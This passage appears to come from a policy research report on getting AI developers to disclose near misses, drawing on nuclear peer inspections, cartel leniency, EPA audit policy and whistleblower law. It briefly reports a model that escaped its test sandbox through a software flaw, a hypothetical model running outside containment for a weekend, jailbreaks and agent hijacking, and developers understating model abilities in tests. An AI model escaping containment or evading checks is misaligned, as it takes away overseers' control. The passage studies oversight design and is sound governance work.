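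Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies need clearer protection from legal and regulatory consequences. Uncertainty about those consequences could make them reluctant to report a flaw, especially one that has no fix yet.

AI developers have less to fear from Gold Eagle than software companies do, because the flaws their models find are mostly in other people's products. The clearinghouse collects flaws like the one in JFrog's software that OpenAI's models used to break out during a test, but not accounts of how models came to exploit them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* notes that companies should still report active incidents through other channels. Gold Eagle could therefore receive thousands of reports without any overseer learning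 about a near miss. Officials might ask how a model found a particular flaw, and a developer that expected this might prefer to report the flaw directly to the software's maker.

### What testing institutes tell one another

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute test models under voluntary agreements, and neither can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. It is less clear whether either needs the developer's consent to pass on the results, because the governments do not appear to have published the agreements' full terms.

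The US institute that preceded CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It announced at the time that it would work closely with its British counterpart in giving the companies feedback, so both developers knew in advance that the two institutes would cooperate. The institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and OpenAI's o1 soon afterwards, then published summaries. Google, Microsoft and xAI reached agreements with the Commerce Department in May 2026, according to a Guardian report that Meserole cites.

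Developers can gain a lot from these tests. In 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, a system that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a known technique, an attacker could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and later published its own account of them. In the model's terms, b was high, since the tests had found flaws that OpenAI's staff had missed.

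Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, suggested that developers give CAISI a model two or three weeks before its release. If CAISI concluded that the model threatened critical systems, it would immediately tell CISA. CISA's director could then draw on an emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare, but only after finding that a specific, significant incident was likely to occur imminently.

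Their plan does not require the developer's consent to this onward transfer, which makes sense if an attack may be days away. Ball and Frazier worried about leaks and wanted CISA to treat information about models as carefully as it treats flaws that security researchers report. They published the plan a month before the Fable 5 ban. Since the ban, developers have had to consider enforcement as well as leaks.

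Many countries' institutes also belong to an international network, which began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. In its first joint exercise, several institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to learn why testers in different countries got different results. Anyone could download the model, so the exercise needed no confidential information from Meta and therefore no rule about Meta's consent. In late 2025 the network adopted a new name that emphasises measurement and evaluation.

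Comparing test methods does not put a developer at much risk. Exchanging unpublished results would be riskier, because the European Union's representative is the AI Office, which is an enforcer. A finding that a developer gave CAISI in confidence could lead to a fine in Europe. There is no public evidence that the network has exchanged such findings. A published rule requiring the developer's consent before any exchange would still be useful, since developers may otherwise assume that their findings will be shared.

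### How nuclear operators inspect one another

The American nuclear industry has run a forum of this kind since 1979. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut off emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor wanted to warn other plants, but the warning never went out. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake after a similar valve stuck open, and about half the reactor's core melted.

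Utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, its staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant, watch people work and rate it from 1 (best) to 5. The institute also collects accounts of failures and circulates the lessons.

These inspections are the biggest difference from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members hear only what a company decides to tell them. A plant manager who hides a problem from the institute has to hide it from experienced engineers walking around the plant. Inspections therefore raise p, the chance of exposure, even for events that leave no trace outside the company.

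The institute shares some of what it learns with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine operators or shut down reactors. It has given the commission its analyses of safety events on condition that the commission does not release them without its consent. Commission staff can also read the institute's evaluations at the plants. The companies have still kept taking part for more than four decades.

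### Why members stay candid

Peer pressure is one reason. The institute tells chief executives how their plants rate against others at a private annual meeting, which embarrasses poor performers in front of the people whose opinion matters most to them. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Insurance is another reason, since the plants' mutual insurer requires them to belong to the institute and considers its ratings when setting premiums.

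The regulator's power supports both. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company that ran it did little. In 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute's president then sent the company a harsh assessment of its management, and its top two executives soon left. Peer pressure worked much better after the commission had shut the plant down.

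A forum can therefore work better when an outside enforcer backs it. The six-company example left this out. A company that leaves the nuclear institute faces higher insurance costs and probably a more suspicious regulator. AI companies face neither if they stop sharing information in the Frontier Model Forum. They also compete more fiercely than the nuclear utilities of 1979, most of which were regional monopolies with little to lose by helping each other. A serious AI accident might hurt every developer's reputation, but it might also lead one company's customers to switch to another.

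### What the public loses

Meserole also wanted Congress to clarify when the public can obtain sensitive information that companies volunteer to agencies. The best-known court decision on this question concerned the nuclear institute. In 1984, the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group connected to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the institute's reports from the commission. The commission refused, citing the act's exemption for confidential commercial information.

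In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court sided with the commission, ruling that commercial information a company volunteers is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. The court reasoned that companies would stop volunteering information if agencies published it. The group seeking the reports pointed out that the commission could order the institute to hand them over. The court replied that the commission had not done so, and that it would not force an agency to demand information it was already getting voluntarily.

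Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on that court, dissented. An earlier test had required judges to examine whether disclosure would reduce the government's supply of information or harm a company's competitive position. Ginsburg objected that under the new test, nobody would check whether an industry's habit of secrecy was reasonable. In 2019, the Supreme Court took a similarly generous approach to commercial information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. An AI developer's voluntary account of a near miss would therefore probably qualify if the developer kept such accounts private and the agency promised confidentiality.

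The decision keeps the institute's reports from the public but does not limit how the commission uses them. The nuclear industry's experience therefore suggests that companies will confide in an enforcer if the public cannot read the reports. It is weaker evidence that companies need protection from the enforcer itself.

Critics of the arrangement point out that people who live near a reactor cannot see its rating or judge whether the commission relies too heavily on the industry's own inspectors. Those inspectors can be wrong. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. Neither the institute nor the commission had caught the corrosion, which had gone on for years. Outsiders could not read the institute's evaluations to find out why its inspectors had missed it.

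The nuclear institute's confidential work, however, adds candid information to what is already public. Plants must notify the commission of many kinds of event within hours, and the commission publishes those notices along with its own inspection reports. AI has no comparable public record, because the state laws don't require developers to report most near misses and exempt the reports they do require from public-records requests. If AI developers copied the institute's confidentiality without such a record, outsiders would have almost no way to check whether the forum worked.

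## Leniency when several authorities can punish

A cartel is a group of competitors that secretly fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Customers often can't tell that competitors have agreed on the price they are paying, so antitrust authorities depend heavily on confessions. They encourage these through leniency programmes, which cancel or reduce the penalty for an offender that reports its own offence. The first to report usually gets the largest reduction. Several countries can often punish the same cartel, so a company that confesses to one authority has to consider what the others will do.

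### The race to confess

In the United States, only the first company to report a cartel can escape prosecution under the leniency programme. GAO's *Criminal Cartel Enforcement* (2011), a study by Congress's audit office, describes the procedure:

1. The company contacts the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and gets a "marker", which holds its place at the front of the queue, commonly for 30 days, while its lawyers investigate.
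2. It admits to a criminal violation and receives a conditional promise of leniency.
3. It helps the division investigate and prosecute the other members, and compensates the victims.
4. If it has met the conditions, the division makes the promise final, typically after the other prosecutions have ended.

The marker lets a company come forward before it knows everything that happened. The company hurries because it fears that a partner will confess first. Suppose that a cartel's future profits are worth 20 to a member, the fine is 100, and the authority has a 10% chance of discovering the cartel without help. Staying silent is worth (0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 100) = 8, so the company says nothing. If it also thinks there is a 20% chance that its partner will confess, its chance of getting caught rises to 28%, even though the authority has learned nothing new. Silence is then worth (0.72 × 20) −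 (0.28 × 100) = −13.6, and the company does better by confessing first.

### What happened after 1993

The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division started the first US leniency programme in 1978. Hammond (2010), who was in charge of the division's criminal enforcement, recalled that the programme was "simply not producing cases". In 1993 the division made immunity automatic for the first company to come forward before an investigation began, and possible in some cases afterwards. It also protected executives who confessed along with their company. Applications then rose twenty-fold, according to an OECD background note, *The future of leniency programmes* (Lapenta, 2023). The rise was also partly due to US courts, which were starting to impose much harsher penalties on cartels.

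A rise in applications doesn't show whether companies formed fewer cartels. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) investigated whether they did, using all the criminal charges the division brought against cartels over 20 years. Nobody can count hidden cartels, so Miller used a model to infer changes in their number from the cartels the division discovered. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump right after the reform. If it also discourages new cartels, discoveries should then drop, because fewer cartels are left to find.

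The records followed this pattern. Miller estimated that the rate of detection rose by roughly 60% and the rate of cartel formation fell by roughly 60%. The pattern held after Miller controlled for the state of the economy, the division's budget and the size of its fines. But the method assumes that the cartels the division caught resemble those it missed. Discoveries would also have fallen if the remaining cartels had become better at hiding.

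### A confession that counts in only one place

Immunity from one authority does not bind another. In 2007 the delivery company DHL told the European Commission about a cartel in international freight forwarding and filed a shorter application in Italy. The Italian authority decided that DHL's first Italian application covered only air and sea freight, so it gave the immunity for road freight to Schenker, a competitor that had applied in Italy months after DHL. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that the Italian authority did not have to interpret DHL's application in light of what DHL had told the Commission.

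Applicants also worry that an authority will share their information with another that hasn't granted them immunity. The US Antitrust Division has therefore promised not to give foreign authorities what an applicant tells it unless the applicant agrees. In 2003 Hammond admitted that some people might object to giving offenders this much control over an investigation, but called the policy a "necessary inducement".

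*Global Cartels, Leniency Programs and International Antitrust Cooperation* (Choi and Gerlach 2010; journal version 2012) examines whether such a promise is wise. It models two firms that run a cartel in two countries. Each country's authority gives immunity to the first firm to report and fines the second in full. If both firms report at once, each has an even chance of being treated as first.

When the authorities share nothing, the firms can confess in one country and keep the cartel going in the other. This makes a multinational cartel easier to sustain than a local one. If the authorities exchange tips and the evidence from their own investigations, but keep leniency applications confidential, the firms face a greater risk everywhere, so they confess more and form fewer cartels.

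If the authorities also exchange leniency applications, the effect depends on how likely they are to succeed without a confession. The table applies the model to an invented example in which the cartel earns each firm 50 per country, the fine is 100 per country, and both authorities have opened investigations. Each entry is a firm's expected profit after fines if both firms make the same choice.

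| Where the firms confess | Each authority has a 30% chance of proving its case alone | Each has a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | −53 | −152 |
| In one country, which keeps the confession confidential | −45 | −90 |
| In one country, which passes the confession on | −150 | −150 |
| In both countries | −100 | −100 |

If each authority has a 30% chance of success, at least one succeeds 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²) and passes its evidence to the other, so both impose fines. A firm that confesses in neither country therefore expects (0.49 × 100) − (0.51 × 200) = −53. If it confesses in one country, it has an even chance of immunity there and so expects to pay 50. In the other country it expects (0.7 × 50) − (0.3 × 100) = 5, for a total of −45. But if the first authority passes the confession on, the firm expects to lose 50 in the first country and certainly pays 100 in the second, for a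 total of −150.

If the authorities share applications instead of keeping them confidential, the firms therefore go from confessing once to not confessing in the 30% column, and from confessing once to confessing twice in the 60% column. Choi and Gerlach also find that with larger fines, sharing applications can prevent some cartels from forming. If each authority's chance of success is below about 29%, the firms are better off confessing nowhere than everywhere, however large the fine. A large enough fine can still make them confess, but only because it tempts each firm to betray the other.

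The model may overstate the danger, because in it, every confession that one authority passes on leads to a conviction in the other country. But its distinction between types of information applies beyond cartels. A company has more reason to confess when overseers share what they discovered themselves, but if they share what the company confided, the effect depends on how much they could have proved without it. A near miss that left no trace outside an AI company is an extreme version of the 30% column.

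### How European authorities exchange leniency material

The European Commission and the EU's national authorities can all enforce the Union's competition law, and an application to one does not count as an application to the rest. In a 2004 notice, the Commission set out how they should handle each other's leniency cases:

1. An authority that opens a case because of a leniency application informs the Commission, and the other authorities can see the basic details. This lets them agree on who should handle it.
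2. The other authorities may not use those details to start investigations of their own. They can still investigate if they learn of the cartel from another source, such as a customer's complaint.
3. The authority may send another the applicant's statement and documents if the applicant consents. The same rule covers evidence from searches that the authority could not have carried out without the application.
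4. It needs no consent if the same company has also applied for leniency to the receiving authority and can no longer withdraw its information.
5. It also needs no consent if the receiving authority promises in writing not to penalise the applicant or its staff using either the material or anything it obtains after the transfer. The applicant gets a copy of the promise.

A 2019 directive is stricter about the applicant's own statement. National authorities may exchange it only if the applicant consents or has applied to both authorities for leniency.

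The written promise protects applicants better than the American cyber-reporting laws, which let an enforcer build a new case from evidence it gathers after reading a report. Authorities can make this promise because they can still fine the other members of the cartel. In a typical AI near miss, there is only one company to penalise, so an enforcer that made the same promise would give up most of its case.

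### Customers who sue

Customers who overpaid can also sue a company that has confessed. In 2008 Germany's cartel office fined manufacturers of decor paper for furniture and laminate floors. Pfleiderer, which had bought large amounts of the paper, requested the leniency applications to support a claim for damages. The office refused, and a court in Bonn asked the Court of Justice whether EU law protected the applications from disclosure.

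In June 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law did not forbid access to leniency applications, and that national courts should weigh the interests on both sides in each case. The Bonn court then kept the applications confidential. But other applicants could no longer know, when they confessed, whether a judge would later give their statements to their customers.

The 2014 directive on damages removed this uncertainty by barring courts from ordering the disclosure of leniency statements. Customers can still obtain documents that existed before the confession, such as emails between the cartel's members. The directive also limits what a company with immunity must pay. Each member of a cartel can normally owe compensation for all the harm the cartel caused. A company with immunity usually owes only its own direct and indirect customers and suppliers. It owes other victims only if they cannot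 get full compensation from the remaining members.

This still leaves the company that confessed at a disadvantage. Lapenta explains that such a company rarely appeals the authority's decision, so the decision becomes final against it sooner than against the other companies. Customers can therefore sue it first.

The United States had tried something similar in 2004. Victims of a cartel can normally claim three times their losses from any member, but Congress limited claims against leniency applicants that help the plaintiffs to the actual harm from the applicant's own sales. GAO counted 78 leniency applications in the six years before the change and 81 in the six years after. Most defence lawyers in its small sample thought the relief had a slight positive effect, but said that prison and fines mattered most to their clients. The number of successful applicants reporting cartels unknown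 to the Antitrust Division, which are the confessions an authority most needs, nearly doubled after the change. Other changes may have contributed to this increase, because the same law also raised maximum fines and prison terms, and leniency programmes were spreading abroad.

### Why applications fell

Leniency applications fell by 58% in OECD countries between 2015 and 2021, and by 65% across all 51 jurisdictions that supplied complete figures. The pandemic doesn't explain most of the decline, because the average was already down 42% by 2019. According to Competition Policy International (2022), investigations fell by 38% and cartel decisions by only 18% between 2015 and 2020.

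Lapenta doubts the optimistic explanation that leniency worked and left fewer cartels to report, because studies from the United States and Europe suggest that most cartels still go undetected and that the proportion has hardly changed.

Business groups say companies are discouraged from applying for leniency because so many parties can make them pay. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, points to private lawsuits, the cost of applying in several jurisdictions, and differences between leniency programmes. Its members would benefit from weaker liability, but competition agencies have recognised part of the problem. In July 2020 they published guidance on coordinating leniency across borders, partly to reduce the disincentives to apply, PYMNTS reported.

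The evidence on whether the risk of lawsuits deters leniency applications is mixed. In a laboratory experiment that Lapenta describes, players applied for leniency less often when victims could claim damages, but the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the nine EU countries that Lapenta examined received fewer applications after making it easier to sue, though in some the decline had begun before the change. Applications also fell in the United States, where the rules on damages had not recently changed.

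Another explanation is that authorities came to rely too much on confessions. Between 2006 and 2017, all but two of the European Commission's cartel investigations began with an immunity applicant. If an authority stops looking for cartels itself, companies risk less by staying silent and eventually confess less often. The fall in investigations fits this explanation, but authorities could also have opened fewer investigations because they had fewer applications to follow up.

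Lapenta concludes that no single cause was large enough to explain the decline, which seems right. The decline may also be temporary. Allen & Overy's *General downturn in immunity leniency cases continues* reports that the European Commission received twice as many leniency applications in 2022 as in 2021, even though the rules on private damages were still in force.

### Companies that confess alone

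A factory that discovers it has been releasing too much of a chemical usually has no partner that might report it first. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such companies lower penalties under its audit policy. The company must find the violation voluntarily, disclose it within 21 days, and normally correct it within 60. It must also come forward before the agency or someone else would probably have found the violation. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

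A company that meets every condition pays no penalty for the seriousness of the violation, though the EPA can still take any money the company saved by breaking the rules. If the company meets every condition except that it found the problem by chance rather than through regular audits, the penalty for seriousness is cut by 75%. Every company that qualifies gets the reduction, not just the first to report.

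In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Inspectors tend to visit places with more problems, so some of these facilities may have had more to disclose. But the result fits the economic theory of self-reporting, in which people confess when they expect to get caught, so fear of inspection can partly replace fear of being reported by a partner.

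Short and Toffel also found more disclosure where facilities had immunity from prosecution for the violations they reported. American states enforce much of the country's environmental law, and the EPA cannot waive a state's penalties, so a company deciding whether to report a violation to the EPA has to consider what its state will do.

AI developers do not yet face comparable routine inspections, in which officials visit a laboratory and ask to see its internal test logs. Without the risk of such inspections, a discount like the EPA's would probably attract few reports of hidden near misses.

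### Whether one office's credit counts with another

Even within a single government, a company may need leniency from more than one office. An antitrust leniency letter protects a company only from the Antitrust Division, so one that paid bribes to win rigged contracts may need a separate deal with other prosecutors. A proposal in FREE Policy Briefs, a series by economists, would create a single contact point where companies could report several crimes and receive any leniency they qualify for at the same time.

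The Justice Department has moved some way towards this. Under its Criminal Division's 2025 policy, prosecutors normally decline to charge a company that discloses a crime voluntarily, cooperates fully and puts things right, if there are no aggravating circumstances. A company can also get credit if it first disclosed the crime in good faith to another part of the department. In March 2026 the department adopted a single policy for corporate crime across its offices, but antitrust cases remain under the leniency programme.

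The Justice Department's National Security Division, which handles criminal breaches of export controls, warned companies in an earlier policy that they would not get its credit for self-disclosure if they reported a potentially deliberate breach only to a regulatory agency. An AI developer that told CAISI about a possible crime should therefore not assume that it had also earned credit with the department. Federal policies also do not bind state attorneys general.

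If credit did carry over, a developer would have less to fear from an onward transfer. In the earlier illustration, disclosure under pooled oversight cost 26 and silence cost 15. If the enforcer halved its penalty of 40 because the developer had already come forward, disclosure would cost 4 + (0.6 × 20) − 2 = 14, less than silence, so the developer would disclose. It might want the first overseer to forward its dated report as proof that it had not waited to be caught.

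### Where AI developers would have to race

Cartel leniency works because members fear that a partner will confess first and because immunity spares them a penalty. Most near misses inside an AI company lack the first condition and may lack the second. The developer has no partner who might confess, although an employee might speak up. It may also face little penalty, because a model escaping its sandbox without doing damage may not mean its developer broke any law.

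Some developers would still have penalties to avoid, such as California's fines for large developers that ignore their own safety frameworks. But a developer may be more afraid of losing a product, as Anthropic did when the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5. Leniency does little to ease that fear. An authority can forgive price-fixing once it has stopped, but it can't sensibly promise to leave a dangerous model on sale in return for the developer's honesty.

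Developers can race to report a finding when another organisation also has it. Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak and told Anthropic before it told the government, so Anthropic could have gone to officials first, though it had little time. An outside evaluator may also have its own copy of a worrying test result, or a rival may discover that a jailbreak for its own model works on the developer's model too.

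This can lead a developer to disclose a near miss it would otherwise hide. In the earlier example, a developer that expected useful help from a testing institute still lost 18 by disclosing under pooled oversight, and nothing by staying silent. If an evaluator also knew about the event, and the penalty for concealment was 100, the developer would do better to disclose if it thought the evaluator was more than 18% likely to tell an overseer. Sharing among overseers increases this pressure, because the evaluator's report can reach an enforcer even if it was made to a different body.

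These organisations have different motives from a cartel member, though. Amazon had no penalty to escape by reporting the jailbreak. An evaluator may prefer to keep quiet if it wants more work from the developer, or its contract may require confidentiality. A rival may be eager to report because it gains customers if officials restrict the model. A developer that fears such reports can also give outsiders less access to its models, which would remove both the race to report and the extra testing.

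Rewarding only the first company to report would also work poorly for AI. One confession can give prosecutors enough evidence against a whole cartel, but if the same jailbreak works on three companies' models, each company has to fix its own, so overseers need to hear from all three. Reducing penalties for every company that reports promptly, as the EPA does, would give the second and third a reason to come forward.

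## Whistleblowers, evaluators and other outside sources

When an AI company has a near miss, there are usually witnesses, though seldom a partner who might confess first. Engineers see the logs, an outside evaluator may have helped run the test, and a business partner may find the same flaw, as Amazon did with Fable 5. In the earlier model, all of these witnesses raise p, the chance that an overseer learns of an event the developer hasn't disclosed.

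If each employee who knows about a near miss has a 2% chance of telling an overseer, the chance that at least one of them does is about 10% when five people know (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 33% when 20 know. With a penalty of 100 for concealment, the developer that wanted a testing institute's help would disclose under pooled oversight once the chance of exposure passed 18%, which happens here when ten people know. The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, but they don't, since one engineer's resignation may embolden or frighten the others.

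### Matching a tip with a report

Pooling information also lets overseers check what a developer told one of them against what a witness told another. A developer might tell a testing institute about "a containment issue during testing, since resolved", while an engineer tells the attorney general that the model operated outside its containment for a weekend. Neither body has reason to doubt what it heard until they compare the two accounts.

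In the earlier example, a developer under pooled oversight lost 14 by filing a vague report like this one, less than it would have lost by staying silent or being candid. Now assume that if a tip contradicts the report, overseers treat the vagueness as concealment and add the full penalty of 100.

| Chance of a tip | Overseers match tips with reports | Cost of silence | Cost of a vague report | Cost of a candid report | Developer's choice |
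|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | No | 15 | 14 | 26 | Vague report |
| 15% | Yes | 15 | 29 | 26 | Silence |
| 30% | No | 30 | 14 | 26 | Vague report |
| 30% | Yes | 30 | 44 | 26 | Candid report |

Matching makes vague reports a bad choice, but the developer switches to candid ones only if the chance of a tip is above 26%. Below that, it reports nothing, and overseers lose even the vague report. The effect of pooling therefore depends on how often insiders speak up, and there is a fair amount of evidence on this from other industries.

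### Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC, the markets regulator, 7%.

Financial rewards made employees more likely to reveal fraud. A federal law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers, and much of that fraud is in health care. Employees revealed 41% of health care frauds, compared with 14% of frauds in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their job because they spoke up.

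The sample contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show how many stayed hidden. It also doesn't show that fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, since these employees spoke anyway. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested whether it does by using changes in state unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from losing a job. When benefits rose, workers made more workplace safety complaints to the federal safety agency.

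Unemployment benefits would hardly matter to an AI researcher with shares in their company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. But the general finding probably still applies to AI companies, and it suggests that their employees will send fewer tips than the number of worried employees would imply.

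### What companies do after a tip

Those two studies concern tips. Others examine how companies behave once tips become likelier, which is closer to the question of disclosure.

Wilde (2017) studied public companies whose employees had complained of retaliation for reporting suspected financial misconduct. For at least two years afterwards, these companies had fewer accounting irregularities and less aggressive tax positions than similar firms. An irregularity is usually a false statement in a company's accounts, so this is evidence that the companies' mandatory reports became more truthful.

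Berger and Lee (2022) asked whether the mere possibility of a tip has the same effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered rewards to people who report securities violations to the SEC. Some companies were already exposed to similar rewards, because certain states paid people who reported fraud against the state, which could include fraud against a state pension fund that owned the company's shares. Berger and Lee found that accounting fraud fell by 12 to 22% at companies exposed to rewards for the first time, relative to those already exposed.

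Stubben and Welch (2020) studied nearly two million reports to the internal hotlines of more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with hotline use one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. Well-run companies may have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits, so the hotlines may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result is evidence against the intuition that a company with many internal complaints must be in trouble.

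This research covers duties to report accurately, where silence or falsehood is already an offence. It doesn't measure whether companies volunteer more information to overseers. It is weaker evidence about AI near misses that no law requires anyone to report, because an employee who reveals one may expose something embarrassing but legal.

### How a tip travels under securities law

Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC may share a whistleblower's information, without the whistleblower's consent, with the Justice Department, other regulators, state attorneys general running criminal investigations, and foreign authorities. American recipients must protect the person's identity as strictly as the SEC does, and foreign ones must give assurances of confidentiality that the SEC considers adequate.

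These rules protect the whistleblower but not the company, which any recipient of the tip may investigate. The whistleblower may even gain when the tip is passed on. The SEC pays 10 to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, and the award can include money that the Justice Department and some other authorities collect using the same information. Sharing information among overseers can therefore encourage whistleblowers to come forward, while making companies reluctant to report.

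Whom the employee tells first still matters. Digital Realty, a data centre company, dismissed Paul Somers, an executive who had reported suspected securities violations to senior managers but not to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Somers would also have lacked that protection if he had told only the Justice Department.

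An older law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, does protect internal reports, but it gives an employee only 180 days to complain to the Labor Department, whereas Dodd-Frank allows a direct lawsuit years later and double back pay. A careful lawyer will therefore advise going to the SEC before telling the boss, or at the same time. The company then has less chance to investigate and come forward voluntarily. The SEC tries to limit this effect. When deciding on rewards, it treats someone who reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days as having reported to it on the earlier date.

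### Whom California protects, and for telling whom

California's *SB 53* also ties protection to the recipient. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from a research institute that studies AI law, separates two kinds of report:

- **Violations of the law.** Any employee may tell a government or law enforcement agency, or a manager, and the employer may not retaliate. This includes telling officials that the company never filed a required incident report or broke its own safety framework.
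- **Catastrophic risks that break no law.** Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, have protection. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

The second list doesn't include outside evaluators or the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. A safety engineer who has a serious concern but can't point to a violation therefore has to go to the state's main enforcer or to federal authorities to be sure of protection outside the company. Someone who only wants a second opinion from an expert has no protected way to get one.

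The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline and must refer calls to the appropriate authority, but passing on a developer's incident report is optional.

LawAI finds that the whistleblower protections leave out several groups. Contractors generally fall outside the state's Labor Code, though AI companies use them to attack and evaluate models. Staff of evaluation organisations are also unprotected, even if they take part in a government investigation. It is also unclear who counts as "covered", which could mean anyone working on information security or only a small safety team.

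People without this protection can still report critical safety incidents. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the emergency office to give the public a way to do so, but requires it to review only developers' reports. An evaluator's employee who reported an incident this way would risk a dispute with the developer, even though the office might not read the report.

The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, a trivial sum for a large developer. A lawsuit by the employee is a greater threat. LawAI notes that once an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the burden of proof shifts to the employer, and that courts can order the employer to stop retaliating.

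Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief the board every quarter. If Stubben and Welch's result holds for AI companies, the channel may be the most useful part of the law. However, employees may use it in good faith but are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. Someone who reported an honest hunch could lose their job if the company worked out who they were.

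### Federal bills and the European channel

No federal law specifically protects people who report dangers at AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports of "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, health or national security, without requiring that a danger meet a threshold of 50 casualties. Legisletter's bill tracker, *S. 1792*, lists no action after the bill was referred to committee on 15 May 2025.

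In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the text's best chance of a vote. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, also has a section against retaliation. Apparently none of the three proposals had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills it hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

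Grassley's bill has gaps similar to those in California's law. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but proposes amendments. The bill protects disclosures of federal violations, not state ones, so an employee who reported a breach of *SB 53* would have to rely on California law or show a substantial danger. The paper also recommends adding state attorneys general to the bill's list of recipients. The bill covers a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", which lets an employer answer a retaliation claim by pointing to any response at all.

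The European Union has gone further. In November 2025 the AI Office opened a secure online channel for people with a professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models. They can write anonymously in any official EU language and then exchange messages with officials. The Commission said that from 2 August 2026 the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive would also protect people who report breaches of the AI Act.

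That directive protects a company's employees, contractors, job applicants and shareholders, as well as people who work for its suppliers. It also requires a national authority that cannot deal with a report to pass it securely to one that can, and to tell the person who made it. Officials may reveal that person's identity only with consent or where the law requires it in an investigation or court case. There appear to be no published figures on how many tips the AI Office has received.

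### Evaluators as witnesses

An employee sees what happened but may not know what the company told officials. An evaluator with access to the company's tests may be better placed to notice a discrepancy. Gitau and colleagues give the examples of a developer that publishes only its favourable results, or designs a test so that it predictably understates a model's abilities. A regulator reading the developer's summary would not see that either had happened.

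The evaluator's staff would often risk retaliation by reporting this. They work for the evaluator, not the developer, so Grassley's bill would not clearly protect them from retaliation by the developer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American financial law, had the same problem. Senators Grassley and Patrick Leahy complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the protection to subsidiaries' employees in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covered contractors' employees.

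In September 2026, two AI developers promised outside evaluators much closer access. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that called for independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. California also passed laws that month for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

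On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged.

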